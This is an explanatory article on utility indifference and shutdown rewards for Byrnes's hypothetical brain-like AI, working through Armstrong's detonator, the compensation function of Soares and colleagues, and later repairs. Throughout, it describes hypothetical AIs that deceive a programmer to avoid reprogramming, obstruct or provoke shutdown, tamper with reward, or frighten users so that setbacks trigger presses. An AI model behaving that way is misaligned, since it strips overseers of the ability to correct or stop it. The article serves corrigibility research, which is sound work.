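# Utility indifference and shutdown rewards in the reward module of a brain-like AI

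## The shutdown problem and the parts of a brain-like AI

Utility indifference is a proposed way to build an artificial agent that neither gains nor loses when people switch it off. When someone presses its shutdown button, the agent receives exactly as much as it gives up by stopping, so it has no reason to stop people from pressing the button or to press it itself. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the technique for agents that maximize the expected score of a utility function, a rule that scores whole courses of events. The technique assumes that designers can write or at least edit that rule. Nobody wrote one for today's large language models, whose dispositions come from training.

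Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has described a hypothetical general AI that comes closer to what the technique needs. It would learn and plan on the principles of the human brain, and programmers would write the function that issues its reward. The correction might go in that function. Whether it would work there is less clear, because reward and utility are different, and because solving the shutdown problem requires more than an agent that stops on command.

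### Why agents resist shutdown

*The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2022, revised 2026) describes an AI that has the goal of curing cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to reprogram it. The AI first considers letting her go ahead. Once reprogrammed, it would not work on cancer and a cure would be less likely, so this plan scores badly and the AI drops it. It then considers tricking her into leaving it alone. This plan scores well because the work would continue and might succeed, so the AI starts working out the details.

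Suppose a cure counts as 1 and no cure as 0, and the AI expects a cure with probability 0.6 if it keeps working and 0.2 if the programmer rewrites it. Deceiving her takes effort, which lowers the probability of a cure to 0.5, but deception is still better than being rewritten, at 0.2. The AI values survival only as a means to the cure, not because it fears death. Byrnes compares it to someone old, sick and exhausted who refuses to die until they finish their novel. Staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, and gaining money and influence are useful for a great many goals, a pattern the field calls instrumental convergence.

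*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on agents that cooperate when their makers correct them, points out that an agent with almost any utility function can score higher if it keeps operating. This remains true if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Correction would lower its score on the goal it has, so it has a reason to hide the mismatch, perhaps until it is too strong for anyone to correct. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive, prove that they created humanity, and explain that they had intended people to eat their children. People would understand the intention, but they would still fight.

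The argument applies only to agents with preferences about the future, especially the future weeks or months away, because only then does staying in operation have time to help satisfy them. An AI with no such preferences would lack this reason to resist shutdown, but Byrnes expects that it would achieve little and lose out to a less cautious company's AI. People have some preferences about outcomes and some about other things, and they still built science and a world economy. Byrnes therefore doubts that a capable AI must have the full incentive to resist shutdown, but concedes that nobody has worked out how to build one that doesn't.

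The shutdown problem also requires an agent clever enough to see its options. As Soares and colleagues note, it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when an agent can think of disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building another agent without a button.

Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to try to penalize each of these in the utility function. An agent that has a reason to mislead its programmers, and is penalized for "deception", has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition. Even if it finds none, its programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to mislead them. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent in which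 the incentive never arises, and utility indifference is an attempt to build one.

### What a solution must do

To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues reduced it to a model with three steps. The agent acts; the programmers press the button or leave it alone; the agent observes which they did and acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, scores how well the agent does its task, and it may contain mistakes, which is why there is a button at all. Shutdown utility, U_S, scores whether the agent shuts down properly. (Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to take U_S as given, since a safe shutdown is itself hard to define.) The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

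1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. U gives it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. A sub-agent here can be any program or machine that the agent sets running.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

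The last item rules out an agent that is safe only because it is useless. The hard part is satisfying the second and third together. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent will spend effort keeping the programmers away from the button. If the reward is too large, the agent will try to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it. The compensation in utility indifference is meant to be exactly large enough to prevent the first failure without causing the second.

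The list does not require the agent to keep its shutdown button working, so an agent could obey the ban on preventing the press and still do nothing about a loose wire. In their broader account, Soares and colleagues do say that a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers.

In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all five requirements. They also did not expect engineers to fit real agents with shutdown buttons. They studied shutdown, the crudest form of correction, because it is simple enough to formalize.

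### The design Byrnes describes

Nobody has built a brain-like AI. The proposal comes from Byrnes's series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, most recently revised in 2026). Its central idea is that the brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. A model-based system also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to predict a plan's results.

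Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One of them, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. According to Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), this part at first emits signals that are no use to the animal and becomes useful only through experience, like a neural network trained from random weights. This is a narrower claim than the blank slate, because genes still fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, though they do not supply the content.

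The remaining part, under 10%, is the Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes likens its contents to the "business logic" of tax software, with specific rules for specific cases. One rule triggers hunger when the body lacks food and starts rewarding the cortex for getting some. Another makes a mouse run when an expanding dark blob appears overhead. The subsystem's reward signals explain how similar learning machinery can produce such different results in different species. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's, roughly speaking, rewards social status, much as one learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward that programmers give it.

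In an AI built on this plan, programmers would write the counterpart of the Steering Subsystem as ordinary source code. The reward module is the part of that code that issues reward. Programmers could put almost anything in it that they knew how to express in code. But the module has no direct access to the concepts that the learned part forms, so programmers can't make it reward curing cancer just by typing "reward curing cancer".

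Two learned components, a planner and a critic, make the AI's decisions. The planner, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, generates one thought at a time, such as a plan, a memory or a passing idea. The critic then estimates how good the thought is from the rewards that followed similar thoughts in the past. The hand-written part usually leaves this estimate unchanged, but it can override it with its own value, for example when a sensor reports damage. A thought with a high score persists, guides action and leads to more thoughts along the same lines. If the score is low, the thought is discarded and the planner generates another. When the AI has the laptop in view, the planner first generates "let her reprogram me", which the critic scores low, and then the trick, which the critic scores high.

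### What is in dispute

Ideas about hard-wired and learned parts of the brain are old, but this arrangement of them is chiefly Byrnes's own synthesis. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who gave a sympathetic account of it in the magazine Asterisk, calls it "far from validated in its details". He commented on drafts of the series, so he is not wholly detached, but his article offers useful supporting evidence. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored its detailed instructions there. Other laboratories have traced loneliness and mating in mice to particular circuits in the hypothalamus. These findings support the idea of an elaborate steering part, but they are much weaker evidence that the cortex starts out with nothing useful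 in it.

That second claim is the contested one. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the latest revision, Byrnes writes that computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would probably accept most of it. He thinks evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it, because they hold that evolution equips the mind with specialized modules. He expects that researchers who think of the cortex as a network already trained by evolution would probably reject it too. He suspects that many neuroscientists have never considered the question in this form.

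Evidence from newborns, which ought to settle the question, is hard to interpret. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, which fits Byrnes's hypothesis. But a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have disagreed for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Byrnes has assumed the hypothesis for years and keeps finding good explanations with it, and admits that this less direct evidence is the largest source of confidence. That is a reason to keep using the hypothesis, but an outsider need not find it compelling.

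Readers may also be reminded of the "triune brain", the discredited theory that evolution added a mammalian brain and then a rational one on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that history, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers, and keeps only the division of labor. Recent work gives the old circuits a larger role than the triune theory did, and a real brainstem does much more than supply reward. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the cortex controls behavior only through older motor centers below it.

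Whether AI will ever take this form is a separate question. Marblestone notes that the picture overlaps with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposed route to general AI, but that many AI researchers see no need for the continual learning and explicit world model it calls for. If they are right, the design may never matter in practice. The neuroscience could be wrong in most of its details and the shutdown question would still largely apply, because it requires only a machine with a hand-written reward function, a critic that learns from it, and a planner that follows the critic.

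### Utility, reward and value

Utility, reward and value are different things in a brain-like AI, although discussions of AI often use the terms interchangeably. The case for utility indifference depends on where they differ.

Utility is a concept from the theory of ideal agents. An ideal agent consults its utility function every time it chooses, so if the designers edit the function, the agent's next choice can change without any learning.

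Reward is a number that the reward module issues as events happen. Its main work is to train the critic, by way of the prediction error. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the error is

prediction error = reward received + what the critic now expects − what the critic expected before.

Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of 10. If a reward of 4 arrives and the critic now predicts 3 more, the error is −3, and the critic lowers its estimate for thoughts like the one the AI was having. If the error is zero, the critic doesn't change.

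Value is the critic's current estimate, and it steers the AI from moment to moment. When the AI in Byrnes's example decides to trick the programmer, it has not yet received any reward for the trick and may never have tricked anybody before. The plan scores well because it leads to more work on cancer, which the critic has already learned to score highly. Knowing about a future reward also doesn't necessarily change the critic's estimate. A person who has never taken cocaine may be quite certain that it would feel intense and still not crave it, whereas someone who has taken it may crave it badly.

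Byrnes uses "outer alignment" for the match between what the designers intended and what the reward module rewards, and "inner alignment" for the match between that reward and the critic's estimates. Inner alignment can fail even when outer alignment is perfect, because many different critics fit the same finite history of rewards. For example, if an AI loses reward whenever its programmers catch it lying, its critic may learn to assign a low value to lying, or only to getting caught.

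Closing the second gap completely would itself be dangerous, because a critic that predicted reward without error would give a very high score to any plan for seizing the reward module and setting the reward to its maximum (reward tampering). Byrnes concludes that some updates should not happen even though they would make the critic more accurate.

Soares and colleagues wrote their five requirements as conditions on the utility function U, which a brain-like AI doesn't have. Its programmers can write the reward, but whether the AI lets the woman at the laptop keep typing depends on the critic's estimate. Unless that estimate is overridden outright, a reward for the shutdown button being pressed can influence the AI's decision only to the extent that the critic has learned to expect it.

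## How the compensation is calculated

The earliest version of utility indifference used explosives instead of a shutdown button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI with uncertain motives and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. The article *Utility indifference* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this the first proposal for the shutdown problem, though an unsuccessful one.

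### Armstrong's detonator

The detonator by itself gives little protection. An AI that plans to defect (Armstrong's term for turning against people) can simply take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. But if the AI gives an explosion exactly the same score as a successful defection, this extra step gains it nothing and adds another way for the plan to fail. In Armstrong's blog version, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, defection fails 1% of the time if the AI ignores the person and 2% of the time if it deals with them first. An indifferent AI therefore ignores the person, who can still press the button.

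To set the score of an explosion equal to the score of defection, designers would have to know the score of defection. Armstrong points out that if they knew it, they would do better to change it to zero or minus infinity. He has in mind utility functions too complicated for people to follow, so he makes the AI indifferent to one precisely defined event, X, and leaves the rest of the function unchanged. In the blog version, the button triggers a quantum measurement, and X is its result. The explosives go off if the result is 1 but not if it is 0. Engineers can make a 1 as likely as they wish, short of certainty.

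Let u be the original utility function, and call each course of events that it scores a world. Armstrong sorts the worlds in which the measurement takes place into groups that share the same history up to that point. Each group E contains some worlds where X = 1, called E1, and some where X = 0, called E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average scores of these two sets, with each world weighted by its probability. The new utility function v is the same as u except in the E1 worlds, where

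v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose the worlds without an explosion in one group have an average score of 10, and the group also has two equally likely worlds with an explosion, which score 0 and 2. Those two average 1, so the formula subtracts 1 from each score and adds 10, giving 9 and 11. Their average is now 10, the same as for the worlds without an explosion, and the AI still prefers the world that originally scored 2 to the one that scored 0.

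In the general proof, U(E1) and U(E0) are constants within a group. The average of u over E1 is U(E1), so the average of v over E1 is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). Over E0, v is the same as u, so its average is also U(E0). The AI expects the same score with or without the explosion, so until the measurement takes place its decisions don't depend on how likely the explosion is.

Armstrong groups the worlds by history because a simpler method failed. His first idea was to raise the scores of all the explosion worlds by the same amount, so that their average matched that of the other worlds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could then destroy the AI's indifference. In Armstrong's example, an AI is equally likely to have a backup copy or not. Without an explosion it scores 2 in either case. With an explosion it scores 2 if it has a backup and 0 if it doesn't. The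 averages are 2 and 1, so the simple method adds 1 to both explosion scores, which become 3 and 1. If the AI then learns that it has no backup, it has a reason to prevent the explosion, because it would score 2 without one and only 1 with one. With a separate correction for each history, an explosion scores 2 in both cases, so the AI stays indifferent when it learns whether it has a backup.

Nobody could sort all possible worlds by hand, and Armstrong warns that it is dangerous to leave the sorting to the AI. But the groups can be coarse at first. He proves that the correction also works for several histories grouped together, as long as X is equally likely in all of them, so the AI can split a group later when it learns to value the histories in that group differently. People can also check that the two averages agree using only a rough version of the utility function.

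One of several objections from readers of the blog post was that the technique is either unnecessary or impossible, because anyone who knows the utility function can inspect it for bad outcomes, and anyone who doesn't know it can't correct it. Armstrong replied that someone can have the function without being able to foresee what an AI will do to maximize it. The correction requires only the scores, and a simple subroutine could apply it.

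An indifferent AI would have no reason to blow itself up as an easy way to get reward, because the explosion gives it only the reward it would have expected from carrying on from the same point.

The strongest objection was that the explosives are probably not the only threat. An AI that ignores the detonator might still behave well to avoid alarming someone who can cut the power, until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that indifference to the explosives might then have little effect. He also accepted, in the forum discussion *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, that explosives no longer deter an AI that is indifferent to them. He suggested that people who wanted a deterrent could install a second set of explosives to which the AI was not indifferent.

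### Why a fixed payment fails

Soares and colleagues studied the same idea in their three-step model with a shutdown button. The agent chooses its second action to maximize its utility, given whether the button was pressed. It chooses its first action by looking ahead to both cases and weighting each by its probability. The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use normal utility if the button is not pressed and shutdown utility if it is.

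Suppose the agent has three options for its first action. If it works normally, the programmers press the button with probability 0.5, and the work is worth 10 if they don't. If it obstructs the button, the probability of a press falls to 0.1, but the effort reduces the value of the work to 9. If it provokes the programmers, the probability of a press rises to 0.9, and the value of the work also falls to 9. After a press, the agent gets 1 for shutting down properly and 0 for refusing.

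Working normally then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, while obstructing scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Provoking scores only 1.8, so the agent obstructs the button. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down from 1 to 20, working scores 15 and obstructing 10.1, but provoking scores 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.

Soares and colleagues prove that this happens in general. According to their Theorem 1, if the agent can make a press less likely by doing its task less well, it has a reason to do so when the compensation for shutdown is below some threshold. According to Theorem 2, if the agent can make a press more likely by doing its task less well, it will do so when the compensation is above some threshold. In the example the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25, and the agent works normally if the compensation lies between them. Soares and colleagues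 suggest setting the compensation to the highest normal utility the agent could get, which here is 10. Working then scores 10, provoking a press scores 9.9 and obstructing one scores 9.1.

The safe range narrows as manipulation gets easier. If obstructing a shutdown and provoking one each reduce the agent's reward by 0.1 instead of 1, the compensation has to lie between about 9.78 and 10.03. A highly capable agent is likely to find easy ways to influence its programmers, so its designers would have to get the compensation almost exactly right.

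An agent can change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed without manipulating anyone. For example, taking extra trouble to build an obedient sub-agent may reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. That reason doesn't justify deliberately doing harm to provoke a press, which overly large compensation also rewards.

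Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found both failures in a simulation. His agent runs a car factory and can use part of its capacity to lobby for its button to be pressed earlier or later. The button tells the agent to stop making petrol cars, not to close the factory. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, so the agent switches to electric cars. The agent lobbied for a later press when Holtman set the reward for an electric car after the press at 1.5 or less, for an earlier press when he set it at 2.5 or more, and not at all when he set it at exactly 2.

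Even a correct payment may not stay correct. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose by stopping. In the three-action example, let the payment be 10 and suppose a windfall adds 20 to the value of the work, whichever action the agent takes. Working normally now scores 20 and obstructing 27.1. If bad luck instead subtracts 8 from the original values, working scores 6 and provoking 9.1. Designers can't foresee every such change, and if they reset the payment by hand when they press the button, the agent has a reason to influence the amount they choose. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the designers can program the agent to calculate the right amount itself.

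### The bonus and the penalty

Soares and colleagues replace the fixed payment with one that depends on the agent's first action, a. If there is a press, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a compensation f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E stands for the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula takes the normal utility the agent could expect if it took action a and no press came, and subtracts the shutdown utility it could expect if it took action a and a press came.

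If the agent works normally, the compensation f is 10 − 1 = 9. After a press, it receives 1 for shutting down plus 9 in compensation, for a total of 10, the same as without a press. If it obstructs or provokes, f is 9 − 1 = 8, and its total is 9 with or without a press. Working normally now has the highest score, so the agent does that.

| First action | Value if no press | Chance of a press | Score if shutdown pays 1 | Score if shutdown pays 20 | Score with f |
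|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 9 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9 |

Soares and colleagues call the two terms of f a bonus and a penalty. The bonus, E[U_N | no press; a], makes up for the work the agent can no longer do, which removes its reason to prevent the press. The penalty, E[U_S | press; a], takes away whatever the agent would gain from shutdown itself, which removes its reason to cause the press.

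The compensation needs both the penalty and the bonus. With only the penalty, a press would be worth 0 to the agent, and obstructing would beat working by 8.1 to 5. With only the bonus, the agent would keep its shutdown utility on top of the compensation. This does no harm when the shutdown utility is 1, but if it were 3, provoking would beat working by 11.7 to 11.5.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the same two terms for an agent that acts over many steps and changes from one reward function to another. When the function changes, the agent receives one extra reward, equal to the most it could still have expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one.

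In one example, a robot at a concert venue first gives wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone with a wristband. If the robot adds up the rewards for the two jobs, it earns the most by giving everyone a wristband, averaging 0.99 per guest compared with about 0.50 for judging guests honestly. The penalty half of the compensation cancels the later gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging guests by how old they look.

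Calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility, which includes f. This doesn't make the definition circular, because f depends only on the first action and is a fixed number by the time the agent chooses its second. An agent that has worked normally and then sees a press gets 1 + 9 for shutting down and 0 + 9 for refusing, so the added 9 doesn't change which option is better. One can therefore work out the second action from shutdown utility alone and then use the result to calculate f.

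### How the agent behaves before and after a press

This is also why the agent obeys the button. By Theorem 3, an agent that observes a press chooses its next action as if shutdown utility were its only utility. But it can obey only if its first action left it able to shut down. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) needs this assumption to prove that a utility-indifferent agent obeys. The agent gets no reason from f to stay able to shut down.

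Theorem 4 concerns the first action. With f in place, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not a press comes, so the probability of a press does not affect an action's expected score. Working normally scores 10 whether the chance of a press is 0.5 or 0.99. The agent will therefore not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

A compensated agent may still tamper with the button if tampering helps with its task. For example, it would obstruct the button if doing so raised the value of the work to 11. Holtman tested this by letting a compensated agent press or disable its own button and varying how this affected car production. The agent left the button alone when tampering cut that step's production by 1%, had no preference when tampering made no difference, and tampered when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman's remedy is to build the button so that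 tampering always uses up substantial resources.

By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximizer of normal utility would if it believed the button would not be pressed. If the button is not pressed, the agent continues to act this way. The three-action agent therefore compares only the values of its actions in the no-press case, which are 10, 9 and 9.

The agent does not hold this belief. Armstrong explained in the forum discussion that his AI knows the detonator works, but behaves as it would if the detonator could never go off. A reader of his blog post had proposed making the AI assign the explosion a probability of zero instead. Armstrong agreed that the behavior would be the same. But the AI would then believe something false, and if it survived the explosion, it would know that something impossible had happened.

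Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the equivalence with a coin. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knows it may land heads, but will receive the same fixed reward in that case whatever they bet, will do the same, because their bet only matters if the coin lands tails. The proof applies only to events whose probability the agent can't influence. The agent can influence a press, which is why a fixed payment of 20 led it to provoke one, and why f has to change with the action. Even with f, the agent can sometimes gain by betting on the press.

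One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that an AI acting as if no explosion will come might start flying an aircraft or running a nuclear plant even when it knows that people are about to destroy it. Armstrong agreed but replied that this was still better than letting the AI take over.

### When a press is certain

The bonus depends on what the agent would expect if the button were not pressed. If an action makes a press certain, this case has probability zero, and calculating an average over it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned in 2010 that this gives the AI an extra way to fail. Carey and Everitt rule this out by assuming that both instructions, to shut down and to continue, always remain possible under the agent's policy.

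This happens routinely in Holtman's simulation because the agent predicts its world perfectly, including a button press one step ahead. When he tested a version of f based on Soares and colleagues' formula, he set undefined expected values to zero, and the agent went back to lobbying for delay.

In the three-action example, suppose the programmers are certain to press the button if the agent works normally. If zero replaces the missing bonus, working scores 0 and obstructing still scores 9, so the agent obstructs. If 20 replaces it, working scores 20, and the agent has a reason to seek out actions that make a press certain. Any constant would be a fixed reward again, and the designers would again have to guess the right amount.

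Armstrong's quantum measurement avoids the problem. Even if the person is certain to press the button, the measurement might come out as 0 and nothing would explode, so the AI always has a case without an explosion to compare with. The drawback is that the detonator occasionally fails, though engineers can make the failures as rare as they like.

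## When the comparison is made, and the bets it can invite

The compensation f depends only on the agent's first action. The agent may learn a lot between that action and the button press, but its expected total after a press stays at the level set by the action. It can therefore raise its expected total by arranging for the press to come when it learns that it would otherwise do worse than that level.

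### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Just watching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The bonus in f is the normal utility the agent could expect given no press, which here means given heads, so the bonus is 10. On heads the agent gets 10 from its task, and on tails the arm presses the button and the compensation brings the agent's total to 10 as well. The arm raises the expected score from 5 to 10 without changing the coin's odds. The agent therefore builds it and causes its own shutdown, which the third requirement was meant to prevent.

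A compensated agent still gains nothing just by making a press more likely. It gains from the arm because the arm changes which outcomes occur with a press.

The same trick makes bad gambles attractive. Suppose the agent can do a safe job worth 10, or take a gamble that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding 1,000 and otherwise yields nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average. But if the agent arranges for the button to be pressed after every loss, the button goes unpressed only when the agent wins, so the gamble scores 1,000. Soares and colleagues point out that this works however unlikely the favorable outcome is. They add that an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever the outcome is unfavorable, so that the programmers press the button.

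In the mirror case, somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. The case without a press now contains only tails, so the agent scores 0 however the coin lands. Removing the arm brings its score back to 5. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent a press that would follow good news, which breaks the second requirement. Programmers can play the same role as the arm, because an event that normal utility wrongly scores very highly may be what makes them press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent would then have an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer react that way.

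They compare this behavior to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that the theory promotes "an irrational policy of managing the news". If a gene caused both cancer and a taste for cigarettes, refusing a cigarette would be good news about one's genes, but it wouldn't improve them. Similarly, the agent with the arm acts as if committing to press the button on tails could keep the coin from landing tails.

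The comparison is imperfect because this agent knows that tails will come up half the time, and it really does receive 10 when that happens. The mistake is in the payment formula, so designers can try to correct the formula without changing how the agent makes decisions.

### Waiting for the coin

One correction is to calculate the payment at the moment of the press, when the coin has already landed. After tails, continuing is worth 0, so the compensation brings the agent's total to 0. With the arm, the agent now gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so it averages 5, the same as by watching. If the arm takes any effort to build, watching is better. The arm that presses on heads is also harmless, because a press after heads brings the total to 10 and the average stays at 5. The gamble is worth 1 again, with or without a press after each loss.

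This works for more than coins. A press now gives the agent a reward equal to what it could have expected by carrying on from that point. The agent therefore can't raise its average reward by choosing when to be stopped, just as someone selling a lottery ticket can't raise their average return by choosing when to sell if the buyer always pays the ticket's current fair price.

Armstrong's 2010 version already had this property, because it made a separate correction for each history leading up to the explosion. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the property, because they calculate their extra reward just after the reward function changes, from everything the agent has observed by then. Until the change, the agent acts on the old function as if no change were coming.

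A late calculation can still go wrong if it leaves out what the press shows about the coin. Suppose the arm can see the coin but the agent can't. If the payment is based only on what the agent knew just before the press, continuing is valued at 5. The agent then gets 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5, so the arm is once again worth building. The calculation has to account for the fact that a press means the coin landed tails.

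The payment also has to be calculated from the agent's own probabilities, even where these differ from the true ones, as Armstrong and O'Rourke stress. In a brain-like AI, these probabilities would naturally come from the critic. The agent expects to gain from a button press if the payment rests on a higher estimate than its own, and to lose if the estimate is lower.

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit another weakness. The extra reward is unstable, because an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full penalty, so that the agent keeps a small fraction of what it earns under the new function and has a reason not to delete the extra reward. They think the agent would probably still behave as intended. At a shutdown button, however, the same change would make a press slightly better than no press. If shutting down is worth 1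 and the agent keeps a hundredth of it, the agent gains 0.01 from each press, which is enough to matter if it can cause a press without giving anything up.

### A rediscovery in 2025

The late baseline came up again in September 2025, when the LessWrong user Raemon posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. The post reprints material that Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In MIRI's account, a computer scientist proposes a series of repairs, and one "clever idea" turns out to be equivalent to an AI that believes nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI has a reason to terrify its user after every setback, so that setbacks and presses coincide. The frightened user plays the same role here as the arm in the coin example.

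One commenter replied with a scheme they had devised independently and then recognized as utility indifference with a known repair. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his pay for the difference in travel time from where he is standing. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. The device needs no special powers, because someone could write the payment schedule in advance, or an actuary could work it out afterwards.

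Bob gains nothing by frightening Alice. If a traffic jam delays him by 40 minutes, a press doesn't recover the £40, because the device takes the jam into account. MIRI's dismissal therefore applies to a payment fixed in advance but not to this one. However, the scheme depends on a good estimate. If the device estimates that Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge when he knows that a closed road makes it 50, a press is worth an extra £30 to him.

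The comment drew no direct reply, but other parts of the thread are relevant. MIRI's text requires more than a harmless switch between two goals. The AI must also keep the button working and install the same button in any robots it builds. Bob has no reason to do either, and the commenter acknowledges that Bob won't spend even one second on a route that would leave him well placed for both destinations. The commenter claimed only to have solved the narrow problem of switching goals without giving the AI a reason to control the button. That claim seems right if the estimates are accurate.

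Other participants, including Jan Kulveit, doubted that one should model a capable AI as maximizing expected utility, since people, companies and language models fit that description badly. Defenders answered that expected utility theory is still the best available theory of rational agents. If the critics are right, MIRI's pessimism loses some of its support. So does the London scheme, because the argument that Bob is indifferent assumes that he maximizes his expected pay.

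### A way around the button

Bob never has the option of walking out of range of Alice's signal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies an AI that does have that option. The AI tries to learn what a person values from the person's instructions. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. One AI in ten has a sign error in its reward function and scores the risky plan as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the plan is worth −50, but the faulty AI scores it at 54 and carries it out whatever the person says.

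The two misfortunes coincide in 5% of cases, which contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining cases can't make up the loss. With a hard-wired shutdown button, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the AI starts the risky plan. This yields 1 from the nine in ten AIs that are sound and 0 from the faulty one, which raises the average to 0.9.

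Carey then adds a detour around the state in which the button works, and compensates the AI for being shut down. The compensation equals what the AI would expect from continuing once it has reached that state. If the detour carries a small penalty, the faulty AI takes the normal route and lets the person stop it, and the average is 0.9 again. If the detour brings a small gain, the faulty AI takes it and the loss of 2.5 returns. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small penalty, because an AI might find another use for the hardware or computing power that the button takes up.

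Suppose, for illustration, that the faulty AI expects 54 from its plan and the detour adds 0.1. A press would give it 54, while the detour is worth 54.1. The compensation matches what the AI could still get from its current state, but the AI had a better option before it reached that state.

Setting the baseline earlier, as f does, wouldn't fix this problem. f compares all actions by their value when no press comes, which is 54.1 for the detour. Holtman's agent tampered with its button for the same reason. The late baseline stops the betting on coins, but it doesn't fix this problem either.

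Carey considers a different baseline, in which the reward for shutting down equals what the AI would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether. That would be 54.1 in the example, so the AI would lose nothing by going where the person can stop it. But it would gain nothing either, and the theory doesn't determine which of two tied options the AI picks. Designers could tell it to break ties by doing what the person recommends. But the AI would face a tie wherever shutdown was possible, so it would defer to the person in all those states, and there would be little point in letting it act on its own. Carey leaves this problem unsolved and favors a small, verified module that can override the AI's actions, together with "some small incentive" for the AI to keep it.

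### Holding the button up

Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to bet, but left the idea for later work. Their bonus is conditional on the button not being pressed, so with the arm in place it leaves out every toss that lands tails. A causal baseline, usually written do(no press), is instead what would happen if something from outside held the button up and everything else went on as before. The coin would still land tails half the time, so the bonus for building the arm falls from 10 to 5.

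That change is not enough by itself. The agent still earns 10 from its task on heads and now receives 5 on tails, so using the arm is worth 7.5 on average, while watching is worth 5. A payment of 5 is fair before the toss but too high after tails, which is the only time the arm triggers it. Designers can wait for the coin to land, as before, or make the agent evaluate its whole plan as if something were holding the button up.

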